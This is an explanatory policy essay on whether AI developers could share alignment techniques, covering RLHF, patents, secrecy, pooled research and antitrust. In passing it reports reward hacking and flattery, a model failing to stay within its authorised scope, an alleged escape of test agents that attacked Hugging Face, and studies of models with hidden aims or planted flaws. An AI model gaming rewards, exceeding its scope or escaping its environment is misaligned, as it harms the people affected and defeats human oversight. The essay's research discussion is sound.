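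A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on huge amounts of text. This training doesn't teach the model to do what people ask. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said its GPT-3 model could produce untruthful or toxic text partly because it had been trained to predict the next word on web pages rather than to carry out a user's task safely.

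Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI model behave as its developers intend, or for testing whether it does. They include training methods, tests for bad behaviour, and tools for examining a model's internal workings. The rough equivalents in drug research are the chemistry that improves a molecule, the safety studies, and the crystal structure that shows how the molecule binds.

### Training with human feedback

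The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which suits goals that are easy to recognise but hard to define. IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* gives the example of humour, because people can easily rate jokes but nobody can write a formula for "funny".

OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Scale AI, which supplied some of the workers, describes the process, which has four steps:

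1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that matches the rankings.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

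The reward model turns a difference in scores into a prediction of which answer people will prefer. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that the person chooses A is 73 per cent. If the person chooses B instead, training lowers A's score and raises B's. After many thousands of comparisons the reward model can score answers that nobody has read, so the fourth step needs no further human judgements.

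The reward model approximates what people want, and a language model trained against it for too long will learn to give bad answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its earlier version. The model exploits errors in the scores if the penalty is too small and barely changes if it is too large. Developers need experiments to find the right size, and the result is typical of the know-how a company can keep to itself.

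OpenAI got the balance between reward signals wrong in an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew the update in April 2025. It later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaces some human judgements with written principles that it calls a constitution. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses these principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. TechInformed adds that Claude also ranks possible answers, and that Anthropic uses these rankings to train later models. The method needs fewer people, but it depends on the model applying the principles sensibly.

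### Tests and tools for looking inside

A test for bad behaviour puts a model in a situation where it might lie, flatter, help someone build a weapon or disable the controls placed on it. Developers now often use one AI model to play the user and another to grade the conversations, because people can't read enough of them.

Publishing a test can spoil it, because if the questions and good answers get into training data, a model can pass without behaving any better elsewhere. The SGC has the same problem with its benchmarking challenges. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep some questions secret, but not the method of testing.

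Tools for reading a model's internal workings are the least mature kind of alignment technique. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small separate network that breaks these lists down into "features", many of which match recognisable ideas. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When its researchers strengthened the feature, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer. Such an experiment requires access to the model's internal numbers, and Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat it on Claude.

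### Patents on alignment methods

OpenAI owns many patents, but few of them concern alignment. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) covers the company's 69 patent families, each a group of filings that protect one invention. OpenAI filed 49 of these itself, all since mid-2022, and acquired the rest with two start-ups. PatentVest, which sells patent research, found no family on model architecture, pre-training (the first stage of training, on general text) or alignment methods. Most of the filings cover products, such as Canvas, a writing tool for which OpenAI filed a patent application three days before releasing it.

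PatentVest attributes the pattern to what competitors can see. They can copy features that appear on a screen, so OpenAI patents those, but its training recipes stay on its own computers. OpenAI had also published some of its most important methods, including RLHF, which makes them prior art. Others may still patent improvements to them, as with the SGC's hits.

The finding of no alignment patents depends on how one defines alignment. PatentVest's own list includes a method for training a model to detect hateful or violent text, a filter that removes personal information, and an automatic check that assistants built by users comply with OpenAI's policies. One application covers using people's reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, as training feedback, which is close to RLHF. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) quotes a granted claim containing the phrase "aligning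 the language model". A competitor normally infringes a claim only by doing everything in it, so a claim that includes alignment as one element doesn't give OpenAI control of alignment in general.

Anthropic has far fewer patents, and it seems to have bought nearly all of them. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counts 61 and GreyB counts 39, but both sort them into 18 families, so the gap probably comes from what each firm counts as a patent. No title on GreyB's list mentions human feedback or a constitution. A few patents cover topics close to alignment, such as detecting attacks on a model or reducing statistical bias, but they belong to the older part of the portfolio, much of which PatentVest traces to IBM.

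PatentVest lists one patent family as filed by Anthropic itself, covering an agent that operates software by looking at the screen, but Anthropic probably bought this one too. The family dates from 20 March 2024. Another agent patent that Anthropic holds, reproduced on Justia, is based on applications filed that same day with titles such as "Fuyu-8B" and "Adept Experiments". Adept was a start-up that built agents, and Fuyu-8B was one of its models. PARAT, a database of companies' AI research, lists no AI patents filed by Anthropic between 2014 and 2024.

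Google has gone further towards patenting training methods. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, applied for a patent on training a "speaker" network to write text, such as a picture caption, with "listener" networks that correct it, according to The Daily Upside's *DeepMind’s AI Training Tech Shows The Need for Speed*. This resembles the last step of RLHF, with other networks supplying the judgement. Patsnap, another seller of patent research, mentions a 2024 international application by Google on training with people in the loop. Patent examiners may reject an application or narrow it considerably.

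These searches also miss recent applications, because patent offices usually publish them about 18 months after filing. In July 2026, PatentVest could see little that OpenAI had filed since early 2025. A developer that changed its policy on alignment patents in 2025 could have dozens of applications that nobody outside the company knows about.

### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI promised on 11 October 2024 to use its patents only defensively, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). Under OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), the promise holds as long as a party doesn't threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

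The last condition could matter for alignment research. Someone who publishes a way to defeat a model's safeguards may help every developer fix the weakness, but OpenAI could argue that the publication harmed its users. The pledge doesn't define harm. Crouch (2024), who writes about patent law, compares the pledge with Elon Musk's 2014 announcement that Tesla was opening its patents, and suspects it may be more public relations than commitment.

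Courts have had little chance to rule on the legal force of such promises. The first case concerned Moderna, which promised in 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic and changed its position in 2022. The High Court in London later treated the promise as a real permission that Moderna had been able to end. If other courts agree, a laboratory could rely on OpenAI's pledge for past work, but not necessarily for future work.

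The pledge also covers only patents. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh points out that OpenAI can still enforce its copyright, trade secrets and terms of service. These matter more for alignment than patents do, because OpenAI has few alignment patents to give up.

### A patent pool for members

In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech announced a larger arrangement, the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL. Its members license each other's patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. eBay, TD Bank Group, Block and Figma also joined at the start, and Canon and Fujitsu followed, bringing the total to eleven. OpenAI and Google are not members.

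Each member pays $25,000 a year, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*. The licence covers foundation models and the software and services that support them, but not hardware, user interfaces or finished applications. It would probably cover a patent on a training method such as RLHF.

SAIL binds its members more firmly than OpenAI's pledge binds OpenAI. Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) explains that a company that leaves can't withdraw licences it has already granted, and that anyone who later buys its patents must respect those licences. But a university laboratory outside the pool gets nothing, because only members benefit, whereas the SGC's results are free to everyone.

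The pool also doesn't require members to share source code, data or trade secrets. It makes it safer for Anthropic and Meta to use similar methods, but neither has to tell the other how its methods work.

SAIL's founders worry most about patent owners who build no models themselves and so have no reason to swap licences. In July 2026 the University of Tennessee's licensing arm sued Anthropic over two neural-network patents that it had never used against anyone before (Ritti, 2026, *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents*). The law firm Finnegan quotes a forecast that a wave of AI patent cases "is being seeded now but has not yet fully arrived". A developer can't defend itself against an outsider like the university by joining SAIL or by leaving its own methods unpatented.

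### What developers keep secret

Developers mostly keep private the details needed to make a published method work. These include the prompts and human rankings, the number of comparisons, the size of the penalty in RLHF, the weight given to each reward, and the attempts that failed.

OpenAI used to publish more of this. Its InstructGPT paper of March 2022 gave the settings and the size of each dataset: about 13,000 prompts for the written answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the final step. It also reported that OpenAI had hired 40 contractors after a screening test. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

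Some secrecy protects the public, since a detailed account of how a model learned to refuse requests about weapons could help someone undo the training. But disclosing the size of a dataset or the cost of a failed experiment is rarely dangerous, so companies probably withhold these details for commercial reasons. In its 2026 filing for a share sale, Anthropic warns investors that hackers, foreign states or its own staff could take proprietary information, and that people might get jobs there under false identities to do so, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

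Failed attempts are the hardest part for outsiders to recover, because nobody can infer them from a finished product. They are also useful, as the SGC found when it started to publish molecules that didn't bind. Developers sometimes report them. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and that they would give such work lower priority. Another laboratory could then skip the same experiment. Companies don't have to publish such results, so outsiders can't tell how many they have withheld.

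### Published methods and open tools

AI developers share many of their alignment methods. RLHF goes back to a June 2017 paper by researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, which were already competitors. The researchers asked people to choose between pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and trained a reward model on the choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

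In later releases, developers describe the method and give away some material but keep their best models and much of the data.

| Date | Work | What the developer released | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Method, settings and size of the datasets | Trained models and most of the data |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's early work on RLHF | Method and more than 160,000 human comparisons | Trained models |
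| December 2022 | Anthropic's constitutional training | Method and the principles it used | Trained models |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope | Sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models | Equivalent tools for Gemini, its main commercial model |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's Petri, which tests models through automated conversations | The code and a set of test scenarios | Some of its internal tests |
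| January 2026 | Claude's current constitution | The full text, free for any use | The training examples made from it |

Anthropic published Claude's constitution under a Creative Commons CC0 licence, which gives up practically all copyright (Azar 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Anyone may copy it, change it or train a rival model on it. But a rival can't learn from the text alone how many examples Anthropic made from it, how the company filtered them or how it combined them with human feedback.

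Developers still publish new training methods. In March 2026, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues) described a version of RLHF developed at Google DeepMind. RLHF usually involves collecting a large batch of human comparisons and then training on them. The new version updates the reward model and the language model as the comparisons arrive, and the team reports that it needs far fewer of them. Human judgements are expensive, so the method is commercially valuable, and Google's decision to publish it is some evidence against the view that companies share only what they no longer need.

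Governments and non-profit laboratories have released tools too. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, published its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. That November the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Tülu 3, a set of models together with the data, code and recipes for training them to follow instructions. Its researchers built on published work and didn't need OpenAI's or Anthropic's secret settings.

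### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each company accessed the other's public models through the ordinary programming interface, with some safeguards relaxed for the tests.

OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, while its own reasoning models refused far fewer and got more wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of OpenAI's general models, were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. These findings were useful partly because each company had tests that the other hadn't designed its models to pass. But neither company gave the other its weights or training data, so OpenAI could see that Claude refused often but not which part of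 its training caused this.

The exercise also depended on each company's permission. Earlier that August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. A university group repeating the exercise would have to work within similar terms and would have less to offer in return.

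### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is the closest thing AI developers have to a standing consortium.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people who might misuse them, and dangerous capabilities. If one company discovers a trick that defeats its model's safeguards, it can warn the others before someone uses it against them. The agreement doesn't cover training methods, so it resembles a system for reporting drug side effects more than a laboratory for making better drugs. Members share the information only with each other, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works.

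The Forum also set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in October 2023, and announced more than $10 million in initial funding. The fund pays independent researchers, mostly to develop ways of testing models. Ten million dollars is about what two drug companies pay for five years of full SGC membership, and far less than it costs to train a leading model. The grants help researchers publish tests, but don't give them the companies' data or weights.

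### Patents or secrecy?

Secrecy is currently a larger barrier than patents. No leading developer appears to have sued another over an alignment method. OpenAI has published RLHF, so a new laboratory can use the basic method without asking for a licence, and the Allen Institute has shown that an outsider can build a good version of it. But OpenAI offers no licence through which a laboratory could learn which settings it uses today or what it tried and abandoned.

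The gap is widest for the strongest models. A method that works on a small open model may fail on a much larger one, and outsiders can't check because they don't have the larger model's weights. This is a bigger problem for tools that read a model's internal workings than for tests of behaviour, since anyone with an account can question a commercial model.

The case against secrecy has limits too. Companies' secrets spread when researchers change jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later helped found Anthropic, and their co-author Jan Leike worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before joining it. Such moves spread know-how among a few rich companies but do little for universities. Some of the secrets would also be of little use outside those companies, because a laboratory can't use a recipe for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train if it lacks the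 computers to run it.

The evidence on patents could also change quickly. The Tennessee case may encourage other universities to sue, and developers preparing to sell shares may want more patents to show investors. If developers began to patent alignment methods that they now keep secret, rivals would need a licence to use the methods but could read how they worked, just as Bradner and Qi read about Mitsubishi Tanabe's compounds before they designed JQ1.

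## Whether a no-patent rule could work for alignment techniques

Secrecy keeps more alignment work from outsiders than patents do, so people who want developers to share it have mostly asked for publication rather than a ban on patents. They disagree about who should share it, with whom, and whether anyone would do so voluntarily.

### Proposals for an alignment commons

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the most sweeping proposal. Governments that build advanced AI would publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests, and keep private whatever makes their models more powerful. Suppose an American laboratory finds a better way to detect deceptive answers. Publishing it would let other countries build safer models, and the United States would keep its lead because the method doesn't help anyone train a bigger model.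 The essay predicts that no state agency will do this willingly and proposes a legal duty to publish, with an independent authority to decide what counts as an alignment improvement.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) calls for an open research commons with its own computing power, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He objects that top researchers now have to join one of a few companies to work on the strongest systems. He accepts that a commons would never match those companies' budgets, but thinks scarcity could push its researchers towards alignment techniques the companies overlook.

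*An International Collaborative Hub for Advancing AI Safety* proposes Ethics Nexus, which looks more like a consortium. Its core members, usually the leading AI companies, would contribute original safety research and in return see most of what the others contributed. Universities would offer theory and expertise for a lower level of access, and the public would get edited summaries. The SGC's members contribute money, whereas members of Ethics Nexus would contribute research, and their access would depend on what they contributed. This discourages free riders, but a small laboratory with little research to share would have limited access, and the public would have the least.

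Other plans involve governments more directly. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which a growing group of companies and countries would work together on safety research and secure data centres. Brundage offers the idea to start a discussion and doesn't claim to defend it fully. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes compelling the participating companies to collaborate on alignment. Compulsion would solve the problem of unwilling members, but it would be very different from the SGC, which companies can leave and often do.

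*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) looks for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would want to share widely because it gives them little advantage over each other and benefits them all. It draws a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. This is more practical than treating alignment as a single subject, because it allows a different answer for each technique.

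*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* encourages sharing "even among competitors where needed", but it also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A patent-free commons would not help where a developer already has a suitable method and doesn't use it.

The Alignment Project, created by the UK's AI Security Institute, is the nearest existing thing to a pooled fund. It has £27 million for independent alignment research, more than the SGC has received in an average year. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million) of that. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round, and 60 won grants, which can average at most £450,000 each. So at least one leading developer will pay for alignment research outside the company, though a grant fund has no laboratory of its own where rivals' scientists work side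 by side.

### What a ban on patents would add

The leading developers would give up little under a ban on patents, because they hold few patents on alignment. For the same reason, the ban would free very little existing work. But if the Tennessee lawsuit does lead to a wave of AI patent cases, members would know that nobody could sue them over the results of joint projects. Researchers from rival companies could also exchange half-finished work without first negotiating who would own it, as chemists working on the SGC's probes do.

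On its own, a no-patent rule could make secrecy worse. Patent owners have to explain their inventions, but a developer that can't patent a method and has no duty to publish it will probably keep it secret. The SGC avoids this because its own scientists do much of the work and have to release the data. An alignment consortium would need the same duty, extended to the details that developers now leave out of their papers, including failed experiments.

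A duty to publish is harder to enforce than a promise not to patent. Patent offices publish applications, so a broken promise eventually becomes visible, but nobody outside a company can see a result that it has held back. The consortium could reduce the problem by doing the joint work in its own laboratory and announcing each project at the start, as the SGC's policy requires. Outsiders could then ask about any announced project that published no results.

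Companies could keep whatever they brought to a project, as they can under the SGC's agreements, but they would find it harder to avoid revealing secrets. A chemist can discuss one protein without giving away the rest of a company's research, whereas an engineer who explains why a reward signal failed may have to describe how the company trains its main product.

*How to Troll for Good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests borrowing copyleft from open source software. A copyleft licence lets people use and change a work if they share their versions on the same terms. Copyleft would be a weak tool for alignment techniques, because copyright protects a program's text but not its method, so a company could read the code and write its own. The post also considers holding patents to control how others use an invention. A consortium could license such patents only to companies that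 published their improvements, but it would have to pay for lawyers and would struggle to detect infringement in a company's private training runs.

### What members would still sell

An AI developer's equivalent of a patented medicine is its trained model. The developer can protect the model without a patent or regulatory exclusivity, because customers never receive the weights. A rival that knew every alignment technique would still need the computing power, data and engineers to build a comparable model. In this respect, AI developers could share more than drug companies do and still protect their products.

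A no-patent rule is harder to apply to alignment techniques because they change the product. A protein structure isn't an ingredient of the pill, but RLHF made OpenAI's models follow instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* acknowledges that RLHF improves a model's abilities as well as its behaviour, but argues that techniques vary in how much they add to abilities. Tests, monitoring systems and tools for looking inside a model add little, and developers could remove the sensitive details from methods that add more. This is sensible, but it contradicts the essay's claim that publishing alignment methods gives up no strategic advantage. Someone would also have to decide which details to remove, and the company that owned the method would want to remove too many.

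OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most capable model, is the strongest reason to doubt that developers would share their best techniques. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A model with this fault might, for example, change files the user had not asked it to touch.

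OpenAI had a model but could not make it behave well enough to sell. A rival with a better method for keeping models within their scope could have released a comparable product and taken the customers. That method would have been worth more than a research tool and closer to a finished medicine, which SGC members do not have to give away.

In the same episode, OpenAI would have gained from a published fix, so a developer in trouble has good reason to want a commons. The developer that leads in a technique has the most to contribute and the least reason to join. But a developer may be ahead on one kind of behaviour and behind on another, and it can't be sure where it will stand next year. Developers are therefore more likely to agree before the research starts than after one of them finds something valuable.

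### When a rival's model misbehaves

AI developers have a reason to help their competitors that drug companies mostly lack. The failure of one AI model can hurt every developer, whereas a drug that harms patients mostly hurts its own maker's business and may even increase sales for a rival with a different kind of drug.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the incident as a wake-up call for the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited it in September when he called on all the leading developers, not only OpenAI, to slow down.

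One developer's failure doesn't harm all developers equally. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) reports that California sued OpenAI, not the whole industry. Customers who lose confidence in one developer may also move to another, so a rival's net loss is its share of the general damage minus the business it gains.

An example with invented numbers and two developers, A and B, shows how much depends on this loss. Each developer has an alignment technique that the other lacks, and receiving the other's technique cuts a developer's chance of a serious incident that year from 10 per cent to 6. An incident costs the company responsible $100 million and its rival $50 million. Sharing a technique also moves $5 million in sales from the giver to the recipient.

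If A shares its technique, A gains 4 per cent of $50 million, or $2 million, from the lower risk of an incident at B, but loses $5 million in sales, leaving it $3 million worse off. B gains 4 per cent of $100 million, or $4 million, from its own lower risk, plus the $5 million in sales, a total of $9 million. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a technique that shifts only $1 million in sales from A to B, such as a test for bad behaviour.

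| Who shares | Gain for A and B if sharing moves $5m in sales | Gain for A and B if sharing moves $1m in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $6m, $6m | $6m, $6m |
| Only A | −$3m, $9m | $1m, $5m |
| Only B | $9m, −$3m | $5m, $1m |
| Neither | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

When $5 million is at stake, A does better by keeping its technique secret whatever B does. If B shares, A gains $9 million by keeping its technique secret and $6 million by sharing it. If B doesn't share, A breaks even by keeping its technique secret and loses $3 million by sharing it. B faces the same choice, so neither shares, although each would have gained $6 million if both had. When only $1 million is at stake, each does better by sharing whatever the other does. The companies' combined gain from sharing is the same in both cases, because the sales only move from one to the other.

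A developer will share voluntarily if

Δp × L > c

where Δp is the fall in the rival's risk, L is what the rival's incident would cost the developer, and c is the sales it loses by sharing. The SGC's members weigh a fee against private benefits, whereas here the main cost of taking part is the lost advantage. The result is sensitive to L. If A picked up so many of B's customers after an incident that its own loss fell from $50 million to $20 million, sharing would be worth only $0.8 million to A, and A would keep even the $1 million test to itself.

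A contract signed in advance could rescue the technique worth $5 million, since both companies prefer $6 million to nothing. But each would have to trust the other to disclose its work, which is difficult when neither can see inside the other's laboratory.

### Working without the strongest models

The SGC's scientists can make a protein, crystallise it and test molecules on it in a university building. An outside laboratory can't make a leading AI model, and it can do only some kinds of alignment research without one. In an exercise reported in March 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed.

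Developers have begun to give outsiders more access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on the work, they may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. University groups normally get far less. However, OpenAI chose the evaluators and the terms, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. People who develop a training method also need to change the model, often many times, as well as inspect it.

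A second arrangement would share less. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding deal to test each other's commercial models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. They would use the ordinary programming interface, and neither would keep the other's data. This would protect their secrets but leave almost nothing to put in a public collection.

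Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the obvious substitute. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". OpenAI wrote in September that open models would increasingly approach the abilities of today's strongest systems. An outside laboratory could therefore do much of its development on open models, though it would usually be behind the companies.

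The laboratory could then develop a technique on open models and send it to the companies, which would test it on their private models and report an agreed set of results, including failures. The companies would not have to share their weights. GSK's chemists worked in a similar way when they made probes for the SGC at the company's own sites. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper on cooperation between developers, adds that companies could pool computing power for safety work, which would help smaller laboratories most. The laboratory would have to trust the companies' reports unless evaluators inside the companies could check the figures.

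Some alignment research doesn't need a large model. The Alignment Project's grants, for example, include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. A consortium could pay for more of this work, but companies already fund it through the Alignment Project.

### From one model to another

A chemical probe is the same molecule in every laboratory and acts on the same protein, but an alignment technique may have to be adjusted for each model. The penalty that keeps RLHF from going wrong, for example, has to suit the particular model and reward model. Researchers have to train a new sparse autoencoder for each model, because the numbers inside one model mean something different in another. They can still share their code and their experience of what worked.

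Tests and datasets are easier to reuse across models. A researcher can put the same questions to any model and use one set of human comparisons to train many reward models. But the same score may mean different things for two models, since one may avoid lying because it is honest and the other because it refuses to answer.

The SGC's acceptance criteria could help to deal with both problems. The counterparts in this table, including the numbers, are only a sketch.

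| Test for a probe | Possible test for an alignment technique | What it would guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Strong binding to the target | Cuts the bad behaviour by at least half on three models from different developers | A technique that works on only one model |
| Selectivity | Lowers scores on unrelated tasks by less than 2 per cent | A model that behaves well because it has become less useful |
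| Effect in living cells | Still works in long tasks with real software, and after further training | A technique that works only in short conversations |
| Inactive control | The same training with scrambled labels has little effect | Mistaking the effect of any extra training for the effect of the technique |

A scrambled version of the technique serves as the control compound. If a developer trains a model on randomly assigned human preferences and it still becomes more honest, the preferences did not cause the improvement. As with probes, independent researchers should review the results before the consortium recommends the technique.

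Tests for hidden flaws need their own criteria. Researchers have an advantage over chemists here, because they can build a model with a known flaw and a twin trained in the same way without it. A good test should flag the flawed model and pass the twin. Suppose a test catches 90 of 100 flawed models and wrongly flags 5 of 100 sound ones. If only one model in a hundred has the flaw, about 15 per cent of the test's alarms will be correct. A developer that postponed a release at every alarm would usually be postponing a sound model, so the test would need a lower false alarm rate before anyone relied on it.

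### Choosing problems and releasing results

The SGC conceals which company asked for which protein. AI developers seem to need this secrecy less. Anthropic has published a list of alignment problems it would like other people to work on, and said that the list did not show what its own teams were working on. Naming a general problem, such as detecting deception, reveals little. A specific request might reveal more, because a company that asked for help with agents that exceed their instructions would be hinting at a fault in its next product. A go-between could hide the company's name, but rivals could often guess it because there are only a few leading developers.

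The SGC's nine-month delay before release would suit alignment research badly. Nine months is short in drug development, but an alignment result can lose much of its value in that time because the model it was measured on may no longer be in use. Holland & Knight summarises Amodei's concern that developers now use AI to build new models faster, which shortens the time between generations. A nine-month head start could cover a whole generation of products, so early access would be worth far more to members than it is in drug research, and the complaint that the public gets the results late would be stronger.

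The SGC's original practice of releasing structures immediately is the better model for most alignment work. An exception seems justified when researchers find a way to defeat the safeguards of models already in use. They should then warn the developers before telling everyone else. People who find faults in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to repair them. A fixed limit like that would be safer than the open-ended delays in the SGC's newer terms.

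### Competition law

Rivals that cooperate risk breaking competition law. American courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing, sharing of incident reports and joint model-building. An agreement to pause development is much riskier because it restricts output. He also warns against exchanging prices, release dates or product plans. This could be a problem for a consortium that asked companies to try techniques on unreleased models, since the results might reveal how good a coming product was.

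The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection under competition law to companies that contract to do research together. It requires courts to judge their agreements under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the harm they caused, instead of the three times that amount normally allowed. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, but it excludes agreements that restrict how members sell their products.

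The US competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between rivals in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. The guidelines, published in 2000, included a "safety zone" for joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. An alignment consortium that included all the leading developers would hardly have met that condition. A consortium can still describe its plans to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would object, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop a private company from suing. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has promised a meeting to any leading AI laboratory with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

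Amodei asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear that an exemption would strengthen the biggest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most competition experts asked about agreements to slow the release of new abilities opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help.

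OpenAI doesn't think its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The exemption would help companies warn each other, but joint research that everyone can use probably doesn't need it.

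The critics have a stronger point about standards. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a rival's model can go on sale. An alignment consortium could avoid this by publishing tests without a pass mark and leaving each member free to decide what to release and when. Critics also complain about exclusion, and aicentral criticises Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives its members exclusive access to a powerful model for finding security faults. Publication answers much of this complaint, because a small firm outside the alignment consortium would get everything the members got.

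### The narrowest version

A consortium modelled on the SGC has the best chance of working if it produces only tests, datasets and deliberately flawed practice models. Members can earn little by selling these, so they resemble the $1 million technique in the payoff example, which both developers share voluntarily. They are also easier to transfer between models than training methods. Publishing tests can help models or attackers get round them, so the laboratory would keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

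The practice models would be the most distinctive product. A member might suggest a type of flaw, such as following instructions during short tests but exceeding them in long tasks. The laboratory would train one open-weight model with the flaw and a matching model without it, then publish both with the training data. Researchers could compare detection methods on models with known flaws, much as CACHE checks predictions against laboratory results. Companies would try the most promising methods on their own models and report how often they worked. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so success on the practice models would be necessary but would not prove that a method works.

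The SGC's rules would need several changes. The laboratory would publish its results, including failed attempts, as soon as a project ended, and would delay only warnings about faults in models already in use. Members would keep their training recipes and products. They would pay a fee, as the SGC's members do, and companies could also contribute computing time instead of chemists.

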